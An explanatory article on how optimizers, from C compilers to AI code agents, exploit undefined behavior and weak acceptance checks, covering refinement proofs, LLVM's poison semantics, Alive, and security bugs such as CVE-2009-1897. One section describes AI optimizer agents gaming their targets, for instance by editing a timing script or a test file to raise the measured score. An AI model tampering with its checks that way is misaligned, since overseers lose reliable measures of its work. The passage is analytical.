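# How automated code and configuration optimizers exploit undefined behavior to hit their targets

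## Undefined behavior and what an optimizer can do with it

An optimizer is any automatic process that changes a program or its configuration to improve a measured quantity, most often speed. The most familiar optimizers are compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions and rewrite it to run faster. A compiler must preserve the program's meaning. An international standard defines that meaning for C, the language of most operating systems and much other basic software, but the standard leaves gaps, many of them deliberate. The largest gap is undefined behavior, where the standard places no requirements on what the program does. Compilers can use this freedom to make programs faster, sometimes by deleting code that the programmer wrote for a good reason.

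Suppose a programmer wants to add two signed integers and guard against overflow, a sum too large for the type to hold:

```c
if (b >= 0 && a + b < a)
    report_overflow();
```

A C compiler may delete an overflow check such as `if (b >= 0 && a + b < a)`, along with the warning it triggers, even though the check would work on nearly every processor. On those processors, a 32-bit signed sum that passes 2,147,483,647 wraps around to a large negative number, so adding a non-negative `b` to `a` gives a smaller result only if the sum overflows. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler only has to preserve the program's behavior in cases where no overflow happens. In those cases, `a + b < a` means the same as `b < 0`, which the first half of the condition rules out, so the compiler can treat the whole condition as false.

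*Juggling Knives or Adding Definedness to Combat Undefined Behavior* (2020) describes a simplification that cancels `c` from both sides of `a + c < b + c`, leaving `a < b`. This can change the result if arithmetic wraps around. With `a` at the largest integer, `b` at 0 and `c` at 1, the original comparison is true and the simplified one is false. Actual compilers make this kind of simplification. cppreference's *Undefined behavior*, a page of a widely used programmers' reference, shows a function that returns `x + 1 > x` compiled to two instructions that return 1 whatever `x` is. To test for overflow reliably, a programmer has to check before adding, with `a > INT_MAX - b`, which cannot itself overflow as long as `b` is not negative.

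### What the C standard leaves open

The current C standard, C23, defines undefined behavior as behavior that results from a nonportable or erroneous construct, or from erroneous data, and "for which this document imposes no requirements". The program may crash, continue with wrong results, or do what its author intended. A compiler may also define the operation and document the result, as some do for signed overflow.

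Unspecified behavior is much narrower. The standard allows several outcomes and does not specify which one occurs. *Strict order of expression evaluation* (Celeste, 2026) gives the example of a program that computes `f1() + f2()`, where the two functions print their own names and return 1 and 2. The sum is always 3, but the names may appear in either order. The similar-looking `++x + ++x` is undefined, because it changes one variable twice with nothing to order the changes. Implementation-defined behavior is unspecified behavior where each compiler must document its choice. One example from cppreference is the number of bits in a byte.

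C leaves some behavior undefined partly because processors differ. Celeste explains that early machines passed function arguments in different orders, so a fixed order of evaluation would have forced some of them to make wasteful copies. Another reason is that catching errors takes extra work. In *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft white paper from the C committee's study group on the subject, Svoboda gives the example of a write to position 42 of a five-element array. To guarantee any particular result, even a clean exit, the compiler would have to add a range check to each access and track the size of every array. C instead makes the programmer responsible for avoiding such writes.

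Speed is another reason to leave behavior undefined. In Svoboda's example, `x = (x * 4) / 4`, the compiler can cancel the two operations and remove the statement if `x` is signed, because signed overflow is undefined. It can't do this for unsigned integers because the standard requires wraparound, so a 32-bit `x` of 2,000,000,000 must become 926,258,176.

The argument from hardware has weakened since. C23 removed every representation of signed integers except two's complement (cppreference, *C23*), under which overflow naturally wraps, but it left signed overflow undefined. In a count dated August 2026, *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) goes through the 221 undefined behaviors that C23 lists. The committee has voted to remove 45 items for the next version of the standard. Signed overflow is not among them, though Uecker marks it as something a program could detect at run time and stop on.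 The undefined behavior that comes from evaluation order may be removed sooner. Celeste proposes to specify a fixed order, and cites an experiment in which Microsoft's C++ compiler had to follow a strict order without taking advantage of it. Benchmark programs ran between 4% slower and 4% faster.

Programmers and compiler writers still disagree about how much freedom "no requirements" gives compilers. *undefined behavior in c is a reading error* (2021) points to the committee's 1999 commentary, which described undefined behavior as a "license not to catch certain program errors that are difficult to diagnose". Deleting code on the assumption that an error never happens goes well beyond not catching it. The critics also have a point about history. According to GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples*, programs that relied on wraparound used to work because compilers traditionally did not optimize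 in ways that broke them. But the literal wording of the standard supports the compiler writers, and the study group endorses their reading, describing it as a contract in which the programmer promises that no undefined operation will occur.

People who accept the contract still disagree about when a breach takes effect. *It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior*, a partly satirical blog post, treats a single undefined step as invalidating the whole execution, including everything before it. On that view, the compiler has no obligation to produce anything for a program that always ends with an undefined operation. Svoboda reports the study group's narrower position that a message printed before the program reaches the undefined operation must still appear, which a note in C23 now supports. This rule does not protect invisible steps, such as an assignment to an ordinary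 variable.

In practice, compilers stop well short of what the C standard allows. The *Educational Undefined Behavior Technical Report*, an earlier version of the white paper by WG14, the working group that maintains C, says many compilers avoid certain permitted optimizations for fear of a backlash from users. The standard doesn't require this restraint, and a different kind of optimizer might not show it.

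### Search, target and acceptance check

Three parts are enough to describe any optimizer: a search that produces candidate changes, a target quantity used to score them, and an acceptance check, which is the test or proof a candidate must pass before its score counts.

A compiler such as GCC or Clang does only a modest search, using a series of passes that apply rewriting rules wherever they fit. The target is usually an estimate of speed or code size, since the compiler seldom runs the program it is translating. Developers do most of the acceptance check in advance, when they convince themselves that each rule yields a refinement, meaning that the new program does only what the standard allowed the old one to do. A faulty rule can cause a miscompilation, which is output that breaks the meaning of a program whose behavior was defined, but deleting the overflow test above is not one.

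A superoptimizer searches for the fastest or shortest instruction sequence that computes a given function, and may try sequences that no compiler writer would have thought to put in a rule. It can check each sequence by running it on test inputs, by proving that it agrees with the original code, or by running quick tests first and then attempting a proof for the sequences that pass.

An autotuner usually searches over settings, such as compiler flags or database options, without changing the source code. It tries a configuration, measures running time or transactions per second, and tries another. Before accepting a configuration, it may check little more than whether the program finishes without crashing.

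AI code optimizers are language models that rewrite programs, often working as agents that compile, test and time their own attempts. Many of them write GPU kernels, small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor. The target is typically the speedup over a reference version, and the check compares outputs on a selection of inputs. Unlike older optimizers, these agents can also interact with their surroundings, which may include the test files. NIST, the US standards agency, observed in late 2025 that the ability to execute code makes this interaction very flexible and gives agents many new routes to unintended solutions.

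Acceptance tests usually require less than the specification, because they try only a few inputs, but sometimes they require more. *It’s Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior* reports that most of the programs in SPEC CINT 2006, a standard suite for measuring processors and compilers, execute undefined behavior during an official run. The language standard would therefore allow a compiler to make those programs print anything, almost instantly, but the suite compares their output with expected results and would reject wrong output. Here the tests protect the user better than the standard does, though only for the inputs in the suite. Svoboda notes that such protection can fail because bugs of this kind often stay hidden at the low optimization levels that developers use for testing and debugging, and then appear in the version that ships.

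### Four ways to raise a score without the wanted improvement

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Many sources call much the same thing "reward hacking". For an optimizer of code or configurations, specification gaming means scoring well on the stated target while defeating its purpose.

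The definition does not require the optimizer to have intentions, so it can apply to compilers, which have none. Similarly, when an AI model cheats on an evaluation, NIST considers the result invalid because it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood this.

Unlike a block-stacking task, a program often has a written specification separate from the score, so we can say more exactly where a gain came from. An invented example can illustrate all four possibilities. A power company runs a C program each night to add up its customers' meter readings, and it gives the program to an optimizer whose target is running time. To pass the acceptance check, the new version must print the same total as the old one on each of a hundred saved input files.

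The old program checks for overflow after every addition, in the faulty way shown at the start. The optimizer removes these checks. No saved file has a total near the limit, so the new version passes, and the C standard allows the change. This is permitted use, meaning a gain from behavior that the specification leaves open, but the company has lost a warning it thought it had. Permitted use becomes gaming only when the author wanted what was removed. Permitted use is often harmless and occasionally beneficial. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* describes a compiler that turns `(i * 2000) / 1000` into `i * 2`. When `i` is 1,073,742, the original wraps around and yields −2,147,483, while the optimized version gives 2,147,484, the mathematically correct answer.

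Suppose the optimizer now rewrites the loop to process eight readings at a time but doesn't handle any left over at the end. Every saved file happens to hold a multiple of eight readings, but a file of 1,003 would lose its last three. This is an undetected error, meaning a gain from output that violates the specification but passes the acceptance check.

Alternatively, the new version may be correct on every possible input but fast because it uses all the machine's memory, which severely slows the billing system on the same computer. The change is valid, but it harms something the target does not measure.

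Finally, the optimizer may have permission to edit the timing script, and may move the line that starts the clock to after the sum is finished. The measured time then drops, though the program is as slow as before. Tampering with the check here means improving the result by changing the measurement instead of the work.

One borderline case is a version that recognizes the hundred saved files and prints stored totals for them. It seems like tampering, but the clock and the comparison are intact and the program is wrong on every other file, so it is an undetected error. The distinction affects which remedy works. More tests or a proof of correctness would expose that version and the one that drops readings. Neither would catch the missing overflow warning, since the change is correct by the standard, or the exhausted memory. A proof about the program would also not detect an edited clock.

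Krakovna and colleagues divide the problem differently, into capturing the task in the reward, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the setting, and preventing tampering with the reward. Tampering is a category in both schemes, and an unmeasured cost is a failure to capture the task. Permitted use and undetected error both tend to result from mistaken assumptions. The company, for example, assumed that integers wrap around and that a hundred files represent all files. Distinguishing the two is useful for code because the optimizer follows the rules in permitted use and breaks them in undetected error.

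Only some of the cases in which optimizers exploit a gap involve undefined behavior as a language standard defines it. An AI agent that edits a timer does not rely on undefined behavior in C. Neither does an autotuner that speeds up a database by letting it confirm transactions before they are safely on disk, at the risk of losing the latest ones in a power failure. The database's manual describes that setting and its risk, but the risk goes unmeasured because the optimizer's target is transactions per second.

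## Formal analysis: when an optimization may rely on undefined behavior

The optimizer in the power company example removed overflow checks, and the C standard allowed the change. Compiler researchers make "allowed" exact with refinement, which compares what two versions of a program may do. For each input, list every behavior that the language's rules allow the old version, then do the same for the new one. The new version refines the old if, on every input, everything on its list is also on the old version's list. If B(P, x) is the set of behaviors that program P may show on input x, the condition is:

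B(new, x) ⊆ B(old, x), for every input x

Usually each set holds a single behavior, and the two versions must agree. Unspecified behavior makes the set larger. If `f1` and `f2` each print their own name, `f1() + f2()` may print the names in either order, and a compiler can settle on one. When the old version performs an undefined operation on input x, B(old, x) contains every possible behavior, so the new version can do anything on that input. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that they check refinement rather than equivalence because compilers often change the meaning of code in allowed ways.

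### Replacing x + 1 > x with "true"

Suppose a compiler wants to replace the comparison `x + 1 > x` with `true`, where `x` is an 8-bit signed integer between −128 and 127 and the sum must also fit in 8 bits. (Real C would convert so small a number to a larger type before adding, but the same problem then arises at the larger type's limit.)

| x | Old version, if overflow is undefined | Old version, if overflow wraps | New version |
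|---|---|---|---|
| −128 to 126 | true | true | true |
| 127 | any behavior | false | true |

The two rules differ on one input out of 256. At 127 the sum should be 128, which doesn't fit. Under wrap-around the sum becomes −128, so the comparison is false and the replacement is an error, because {true} is not a subset of {false}. If overflow is undefined, the old version allows every behavior at 127, including returning `true`, so the replacement is a refinement.

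The reverse change, from `true` to `x + 1 > x`, would be wrong because it would add undefined behavior at 127, where the program had none. In *Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, Regehr gives the rule that each step of compilation may remove undefined behavior but must not add it. Regehr's slides also include a C program that tests whether `INT_MAX + 1` is greater than `INT_MAX`, the largest value an `int` can hold, first directly and then through a function. Compiled with GCC, the program prints 0 for the first test and 1 for the second, and the standard permits both answers in the same run.

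### Immediate and deferred undefined behavior

Compilers apply most of their optimizations to an intermediate representation, a simpler language used only inside the compiler. LLVM is the compiler framework behind Clang and the main compilers for Swift and Rust, and its intermediate representation has its own undefined behavior, separate from C's. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Swift, where overflow must stop the program. A function keeps only the lowest 16 bits of two 64-bit numbers and adds them. The sum can't overflow, so the compiler drops Swift's check and marks the addition "no signed wrap", which makes signed overflow undefined for that instruction. The programmer loses no protection, because the compiler has already proved that the overflow can't happen. About one in eight additions in Swift's benchmark suite carries an overflow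 mark.

LLVM has two main forms of undefined behavior. The immediate form covers operations such as dividing by zero or using an invalid pointer, which can halt the processor or corrupt memory. The deferred form covers operations that are safe to carry out but whose results the program can't rely on. Signed overflow is deferred, and this loop shows why:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i)
    a[i] = x + 1;
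```

The value of `x + 1` never changes, so compilers try to compute it once, before the loop. Suppose `n` is 0 and `x` is the largest representable integer. The original program never performs the addition, but the transformed program does, and it overflows. If overflow were immediately undefined, moving the addition would introduce undefined behavior on an input where the original program had none. With deferral, the addition only produces an unreliable result, which nothing uses because the loop never runs.

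An optimizer cannot always move a division ahead of the test that guards it. LLVM's manual on undefined behavior describes a function that divides 3 by `v` only if a condition `c` holds, and otherwise returns 0. Moving the division ahead of the test would be wrong, because a call with `c` false and `v` equal to 0 would return 0 before the change and divide by zero after it.

LLVM at first represented an unreliable result with `undef`, which stands for any value of the right type and may stand for a different value each time the program uses it. This doesn't give the compiler enough freedom to replace `x + 1 > x` with `true`. When `x` is 127, the largest signed 8-bit value, the sum becomes `undef`, which can be any number from −128 to 127. None of those is greater than 127, so the comparison is always false and replacing it with `true` would be an error.

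LLVM's developers therefore added `poison`, a stronger form that isn't limited to the values of a type. Most operations that receive `poison` also produce it. In the example, the sum is `poison`, so the comparison is too, and the compiler may replace it with any value, including `true`. Lee and colleagues also use `poison` to justify widening a 32-bit loop counter to match 64-bit addresses, which makes some loops up to 39% faster, depending on the processor.

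Because `undef` can take a different value at each use, it also makes some ordinary algebraic rewrites invalid. The result of `2 * x` is always even, including when `x` is `undef`. If a compiler rewrites it as `x + x`, the two uses of `x` can take different values, such as 1 and 0, and the sum may be odd. The new version allows results that the old one did not, so it is not a refinement.

### Effects on earlier code

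Refinement compares whole executions, so an undefined operation can affect code that runs before it. LLVM's manual gives the example of a function that prints a message and then reaches a point marked as unreachable, which is immediate undefined behavior. The compiler may delete the print call only if it has established that the call always returns, because a call that might exit or run forever could keep the program from reaching the undefined operation.

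The same reasoning can remove a warning:

```c
if (y == 0)
    warn();
z = x / y;
```

If `warn()` always returns, every execution that calls it then divides by zero. The old version therefore allows any behavior in those executions, including one with no warning, so the compiler can delete the test and the call.

Some compilers use a stricter definition than LLVM does. Lopes's *Semantics for Compiler IRs* gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. If a program prints "foo" and then divides by zero, CompCert's rules require the "foo" to appear, because they treat the program as defined until it reaches the division. The C study group reads C23 in much the same way for printed output. An optimization can therefore be correct by LLVM's rules and still remove output that C23, on this reading, protects. The fault would then lie in the translation from C to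 LLVM's intermediate representation, which would not have preserved the C rule.

### Turning refinement into a question for a solver

Nobody can test a rule on every pair of 32-bit numbers, of which there are about 1.8 × 10^19. Alive, a tool that *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* presents, uses an SMT solver instead, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. Alive deals with peephole optimizations, which replace a few neighboring instructions with better ones. A developer writes down the old pattern, the new pattern and any precondition, and Alive in effect asks the solver:

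*Is there an input on which the old code is defined, but the new code is undefined or gives a different result?*

If the solver finds no counterexample, the rule is correct for the integer sizes that Alive checks. For example, replacing `x + 1 > x` with `true` is correct when signed overflow is undefined, because no `x` makes the comparison false without overflowing. If overflow wraps around instead, the old code is defined for every `x`, and the solver would return 127 as a counterexample for 8-bit signed integers. The full check also covers `poison` and the contents of memory. `undef` makes the check harder because, for each result the new code could give, the solver has to consider every value `undef` could take in the old code.

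Regehr uses Alive to check a change that looks harmless, adding the "no signed wrap" mark to an ordinary addition. Alive rejects the change and gives the inputs 2,147,479,551 and 2,147,482,623 as a counterexample. With these inputs, the unmarked addition wraps around to −5,122, while the marked one gives `poison`. Removing the mark is a refinement, and Alive proves it correct.

An ordinary test might miss this error because a processor can use the same add instruction for both versions and produce −5,122 each time. The error can change the program's result when a later optimization relies on the mark. For example, LLVM may rewrite `a + b > a` as `b > 0` if the addition has the mark. On Regehr's inputs, the original comparison is false because −5,122 is less than `a`, but the rewritten one is true.

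Developers can also break the rule by leaving an old mark in place. For example, suppose both additions are marked in the 8-bit sum (50 + −50) + −100. Neither overflows, and the result is −100. If the compiler regroups the sum as 50 + (−50 + −100) and keeps the marks, the inner addition gives −150, which is out of range and therefore `poison`. The compiler can regroup the sum, but it must drop the marks. Lee and colleagues report that LLVM and Microsoft's compiler have both produced wrong code because they kept them.

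Mistakes like these were fairly common in the code that Alive's developers examined. They translated 334 of the 1,028 optimizations in InstCombine, LLVM's collection of peephole rules, found eight bugs and proved the rest correct. Six of the bugs were among the 44 rules for multiplication, division and remainders. Three of the eight could produce a wrong value, and the other five introduced `poison` or undefined behavior. One faulty rule turned `-(x / C)` into `x / (-C)`. In 8 bits, with `x` and `C` both −128, the original gives −1, but the new version gives 1 because negating −128 wraps back to −128.

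In August 2014, a developer wrote a patch adding an optimization that merged two range tests into one and made a standard Perl benchmark 3.8% faster. The first two versions were wrong. Alive found a counterexample to the first with 4-bit numbers, in which the original code tested whether 10 or 2 was less than 5 and the new code tested only 10. The third version, with a much longer precondition, was correct and still applied to the benchmarks.

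Alive checks rules written in its own language. Its successor, Alive2, checks what the compiler actually did by comparing a function before and after optimization. It either proves refinement or shows inputs on which refinement fails. It examines loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss bugs that appear only after more iterations. *A Validated Semantics for LLVM IR* (Lee, 2021) reports that Alive2 had found more than 50 miscompilation bugs and that LLVM's developers used it daily. According to Lopes, its first run revealed that one of LLVM's own tests required the compiler to perform an invalid optimization.

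### Optimizations that relied on conflicting rules

A solver needs an exact statement of what each instruction means, and for years LLVM didn't have one. Lee and colleagues found that different parts of the compiler relied on different meanings of deferred undefined behavior. Their main example involves two textbook optimizations and what happens when a program uses `poison` to decide which branch to take.

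Loop unswitching moves a test out of a loop. It changes this code:

```c
while (c) {
    if (c2) foo(); else bar();
}
```

into this:

```c
if (c2) { while (c) foo(); }
else    { while (c) bar(); }
```

If `c` is false from the start, the original never branches on `c2`, but the new version does. Because `c2` may be `poison`, loop unswitching is correct only if branching on `poison` is harmless and just chooses one side arbitrarily.

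Global value numbering finds expressions that must be equal and computes them only once. In the code below, it can replace `foo(w)` with `foo(y)`, because inside the `if` block `w`, `t` and `y` all have the same value:

```c
t = x + 1;
if (t == y) {
    w = x + 1;
    foo(w);
}
```

But suppose `y` is `poison` and `x` is an ordinary number. If a branch on `poison` takes an arbitrary path, the program may enter the block, where the original passes the number to `foo` and the new version passes `poison`. The optimization is correct only if branching on `poison` is undefined behavior, so that any result was already allowed for the original program.

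Loop unswitching and global value numbering are each correct under one of the rules, but none of the rules makes both correct. Loop unswitching can introduce a branch on `poison` into a program that had none, and global value numbering can then treat that branch as a guarantee that the value is not `poison`. Lee and colleagues cite bug reports in which the two together turned valid programs into wrong machine code.

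Lopes found the same confusion over LLVM's `select` instruction, which works like C's `?:` operator. `select` could reasonably handle `poison` in several ways, and different parts of LLVM used all of them. In another case, LLVM miscompiled itself. One of its developers found nothing wrong with any individual step and wrote, "It is still not clear which transformation to blame." Developers can't settle such a case by checking each optimization separately until they agree on a single set of rules.

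### The repair and LLVM today

Lee and colleagues proposed removing `undef`, making a branch on `poison` immediate undefined behavior, and adding an instruction called `freeze`. Freezing an ordinary value has no effect. Freezing `poison` produces an arbitrary value that is the same for every use. Under these rules, global value numbering needs no change, and loop unswitching becomes correct if it tests `freeze(c2)`. If `c2` is `poison` and the loop never runs, it doesn't matter which branch the program takes. If the loop does run, the original program would have branched on `poison`, so either branch is allowed.

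The repair had little effect on speed. In a prototype, running times on the SPEC CPU 2006 benchmarks changed by at most 1.6% in either direction, and most compile times changed by no more than 1%. The prototype was not fully correct, because it still contained some faulty optimizations that would have taken more extensive changes to fix.

LLVM has since adopted most of the proposal. Lee reports that LLVM added `freeze` in version 10 and adopted the new rules in its official documentation. Under the current manual, branching on either `undef` or `poison` is immediate undefined behavior, and developers should avoid `undef` except for the contents of uninitialized memory, which LLVM cannot yet represent in another way.

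Removing that last use is difficult because programs can have good reasons to read uninitialized memory. To set a three-bit field in C, for example, compiled code may load a whole 32-bit word, change three bits and store the word again. If a single bit in the word were `poison`, the entire loaded integer would become `poison`. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "byte type" that tracks `poison` bit by bit, and a kind of load that freezes only the affected bits. The release notes for LLVM 23.1.0 list support for the byte type, and the unfinished notes for LLVM 24 list two new instructions for working with it.

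Lobo and colleagues report that developers removed 302 uses of `undef`, or 58% of the total, from LLVM's code between versions 10 and 21. But Alive2 still finds 136 miscompilations on LLVM's test suite, 25 of which are errors only because `undef` exists.

LLVM's developers know about some of these errors and keep them for the sake of speed. One such optimization deletes an instruction that writes `undef` to memory, because `undef` can stand for any value. The deletion is not a refinement, because the memory might already hold `poison`, which is less defined than `undef`. As the term is used here, a gain from this optimization is an undetected error whenever the optimization produces wrong output that the program's tests miss, even though the compiler's developers know about the flaw.

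### Written rules and the author's intent

A proof of refinement depends on the written rules. If LLVM removed `undef`, the optimizations behind those 25 miscompilations would become correct without being changed. A counterexample can also expose a fault in the rules. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe taking part in discussions to clarify and correct LLVM's rules.

Even perfect rules would not capture what the programmer meant. In the earlier overflow check, `b >= 0 && a + b < a`, Clang marks the addition as "no signed wrap", so replacing the whole condition with `false` is a refinement, and a solver can prove it. But the programmer wrote the condition to catch exactly the inputs that the proof does not have to cover. Compilers have removed safety checks from real programs on the same grounds.

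The people who build these tools don't always want the optimizations they can prove correct. One of the 2017 paper's authors discussed the paper in a blog post with the same title, *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, using `x + 1 > x` as the main example. A reader wanted to use that comparison in C as a compact test for whether `x` was the largest integer, and objected that GCC's optimization made the test unreliable. The author replied that they did not particularly want C compilers to replace the comparison with `true` either.

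## Case reports and surveys: C compilers that removed safety checks

In 2009, an optimization by GCC, the usual compiler for Linux, helped turn a crash in the Linux kernel into a way for ordinary users to take over the machine. The mistake was in the tun driver, which lets programs create virtual network interfaces. In simplified form, one of its functions began like this:

```c
tun = get_device(file);
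socket = tun->sk;
if (tun == NULL)
    return POLLERR;
```

The second line reads a field through the pointer `tun` before the function tests whether `tun` is null, meaning that it points to nothing. *PROBLEM* (Kozlowski, 2009), a message to the kernel's mailing lists, gives a short program that triggers the mistake by opening the device and immediately polling it. A null pointer holds address 0, where the kernel normally forbids access, so the read fails and the kernel kills the process.

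*A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2015) explains how this became an attack. If an attacker first manages to put their own memory at address 0, the read through the null pointer `tun` succeeds. In the source code the attack still fails, because the function then tests whether `tun` is null and returns an error. But reading through a null pointer is undefined behavior, so GCC can assume that `tun` isn't null after the second line, and it deletes the test as unnecessary. The function then writes to an address that depends on `tun`, with the kernel's full privileges.

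Deleting the test is a refinement, because every execution in which the test would have mattered had already performed an undefined operation. MITRE's *CVE-2009-1897* (2009), the public vulnerability catalog's entry for this flaw, lists kernel versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1. According to the entry, local users can gain privileges on kernels built without the GCC option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`.

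Kozlowski's fix, posted on July 6, moved the read below the test. On July 17, Kroah-Hartman (2009) circulated *Add -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks to gcc CFLAGS* in a set of patches for the next stable release. The set included Kozlowski's fix and switched on the GCC option for the whole kernel. Eugene Teo, who wrote the patch for the option, had tried it on another driver with the same mistake. Without the option, the null test was missing from the machine code. Teo thought programmers should really stop using pointers before testing them, but that the option "at least makes it harder to abuse" such mistakes. Another patch in the set extended the kernel's limit on how low in memory a program may place its own data.

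Automated tools could easily find the misplaced line. Lawall (2009), in *drivers/net*, posted much the same fix on July 11, after an automated search for code that uses pointers before testing them. In the comments on *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2*, an article about the exploit, msmeissn (2009) pointed out that the commercial scanner Coverity had also found the bug, but that somebody has to read and investigate all of its reports. Brad Spengler, who wrote the exploit, replied that Coverity's report was months old and nobody had acted on it.

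### Overflow checks, a random seed and an endless loop

The tun driver had a bug regardless of what the compiler did. In other cases, the code worked as intended on ordinary hardware until a compiler optimized it.

In January 2007, felix-gcc (2007), in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, reported to GCC's developers that the compiler had deleted `assert(a + 100 > a)`, which was meant to stop the program if the addition overflowed. The reporter had noticed the problem when a security check failed in real software. Drea Pinski, a GCC developer, answered that signed overflow is undefined and closed the report 21 minutes after it arrived. The reporter reopened the argument, which ran to dozens of comments before Pinski (pinskia, 2007) closed the report again, saying the code violated the C standard. Guninski (2019), in *Controversy and exploitability of gcc issue 30475*, later raised the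 issue on a security mailing list and noted that Clang also deletes the check under some settings.

The Linux kernel had a similar check in `fallocate`, a system call that reserves disk space. A user's program supplies an offset and a length, and the kernel has to reject pairs whose sum is too large. Wang and colleagues describe code that rejects negative values and then tests `offset + len < 0`, under a comment about checking "for wrap through zero too". Since both numbers are non-negative by then and GCC assumes that their sum doesn't overflow, it treats the test as always false and removes it. An attacker can then pass two large values whose sum wraps around.

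FreeBSD's C library deliberately relied on undefined behavior. A function that seeds the random number generator combined the current time, the process ID and a variable called `junk`, which the programmer had left uninitialized, hoping that leftover data in memory would add randomness. Reading such a variable is undefined, and the compiler may give any value to an expression that depends on it. Clang discarded the whole calculation, so the seed no longer depended on the time or the process ID.

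The benchmark case involves the SPEC CPU 2006 suite. In April 2012, hjl.tools (2012), in *464.h264ref in SPEC CPU 2006 miscompiled*, reported that a development version of GCC 4.8 had compiled one of its programs, a video encoder, into an infinite loop. The loop adds up the absolute values of an array `d` with 16 elements, numbered 0 to 15:

```c
for (dd = d[k=0]; k < 16; dd = d[++k])
    satd += (dd < 0 ? -dd : dd);
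```

After handling element 15, the program increments `k` to 16 and reads `d[16]`, which doesn't exist, before testing whether `k` is below 16. The program never uses the value it read, but the read is undefined behavior, so the compiler may assume that `k` never reaches 16. Under that assumption, the test `k < 16` is always true, so the loop never ends.

A user, Michael Paton, objected in GCC's bug report that a compiler that finds such code should warn about it or leave it alone. Jakub Jelinek, a GCC developer, replied with the clause of the standard that forbids the read. SPEC declined to offer a corrected version of the program. In January 2013, GCC's developers added an option, `-faggressive-loop-optimizations`, that controls whether the compiler uses undefined behavior to work out how many times a loop runs, and left it on by default. GCC 4.8.0 nevertheless compiled the benchmark correctly,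 according to Maydell (2013), because another patch went in before the release.

An endless loop in a benchmark and a missing overflow check are both permitted use in the terms used here, but an acceptance check based on ordinary test runs would catch only the loop, because the run never finishes. The missing overflow check has no effect until someone supplies the input it was meant to catch, and a test suite may never do so.

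### STACK: searching for checks that compilers may delete

In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013) describe STACK, a tool they built to find what they call unstable code before a compiler deletes it. Code is unstable if an optimizer can remove or simplify it under the rules of standard C but not under those of C*, their name for the language many programmers think they are writing. In C*, integers and pointers wrap around and address 0 is an ordinary address. STACK does not warn about code such as `if (0) { ... }`, which is dead under both sets of rules.

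For each statement, STACK asks a solver two questions. Let R(x) be true if input x makes the program reach the statement, and let D(x) be true if x triggers no undefined behavior. STACK reports the statement if some input satisfies

R(x)

but no input satisfies

R(x) ∧ D(x).

In the tun driver, the program reaches `return POLLERR` only if `tun` is null, but the earlier read means D(x) holds only if `tun` is not null. No input meets both conditions, so STACK flags the statement. A second procedure looks for expressions that can be simplified only under the rules of C. In the video library FFmpeg, it found the test `data + size < data`, which compilers reduce to `size < 0`. The shorter test misses a large positive `size` that makes the pointer wrap around.

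To see how common such deletions were, Wang and colleagues tested six unstable checks on 16 versions of 12 C compilers, including several versions of GCC and two of Clang. The table shows four of these versions, where `p` is a pointer and `x` is a signed integer.

| Check | GCC 2.95.3 (2001) | GCC 4.8.1 (2013) | Clang 3.3 (2013) | Microsoft 11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `p + 100 < p` | kept | deleted | deleted | kept |
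| `!p`, after reading through `p` | kept | deleted | kept | deleted |
| `x + 100 < x` | deleted | deleted | deleted | kept |
| `x + 100 < 0`, with `x` positive | kept | deleted | kept | kept |
| `!(1 << x)` | kept | kept | deleted | kept |
| `abs(x) < 0` | kept | deleted | kept | kept |

All 12 compilers deleted at least one of the six checks. GCC deleted one in 2001 and five in 2013, so a program could lose a check because its developers installed a newer compiler. Lowering the optimization level did not reliably protect the checks either, since compilers from Texas Instruments and Wind River, which mostly serve embedded devices, deleted some of them even at their lowest level.

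Between July 2012 and March 2013, STACK led to 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed, or 161 by the count in the 2015 version of the paper. In Kerberos, a widely used login system, developers fixed all 11 of the problems it reported, and found that an attacker could exploit one of them over a network. The database Postgres had 68 reports:

- The developers fixed nine after seeing that a query could crash the server.
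- Another 29 concerned checks that the Intel or PathScale compiler already deleted.
- No compiler in the study yet deleted the code in 26 more, which Wang and colleagues call time bombs.
- The remaining four were false alarms about redundant code.

One of the Postgres bugs was in 64-bit division. Dividing the most negative integer, −2^63, by −1 gives 2^63, which is too large for a signed 64-bit integer. The code divided first and then checked the result for overflow, but on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors the division stops the program. Postgres's developers had tested this case in 2006 and concluded that it "seemed OK", probably because they were using a 32-bit machine, where the same division silently wraps. They rejected a simple patch from Wang and colleagues that compared the inputs with the two dangerous values before dividing. The developers' own fix tested whether negating the number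 changed its sign, which also relies on undefined overflow, and STACK flagged that too.

Wang and colleagues also ran STACK on the Debian Linux distribution. It flagged at least one piece of unstable code in 3,471 (40%) of the 8,575 packages with C or C++ code. The researchers did not check every report by hand, so the 40% is the share of packages with something to investigate. STACK examines only one function at a time, and it missed three of ten known examples from real systems, two of them because it doesn't model the kind of undefined behavior involved.

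### Security bugs from correct compilers

STACK looks for one kind of damage. *Silent Bugs Matter*, a study that Xu, Lu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, covers every kind they could find in which a compiler followed the language rules but still made a program less secure. They picked out 4,827 promising reports, 1,601 from the GCC and LLVM bug trackers and 3,226 from the history of the Linux kernel, and spent about 1,500 hours reading them. They found 122 bugs of 48 types and reproduced 34 of the types.

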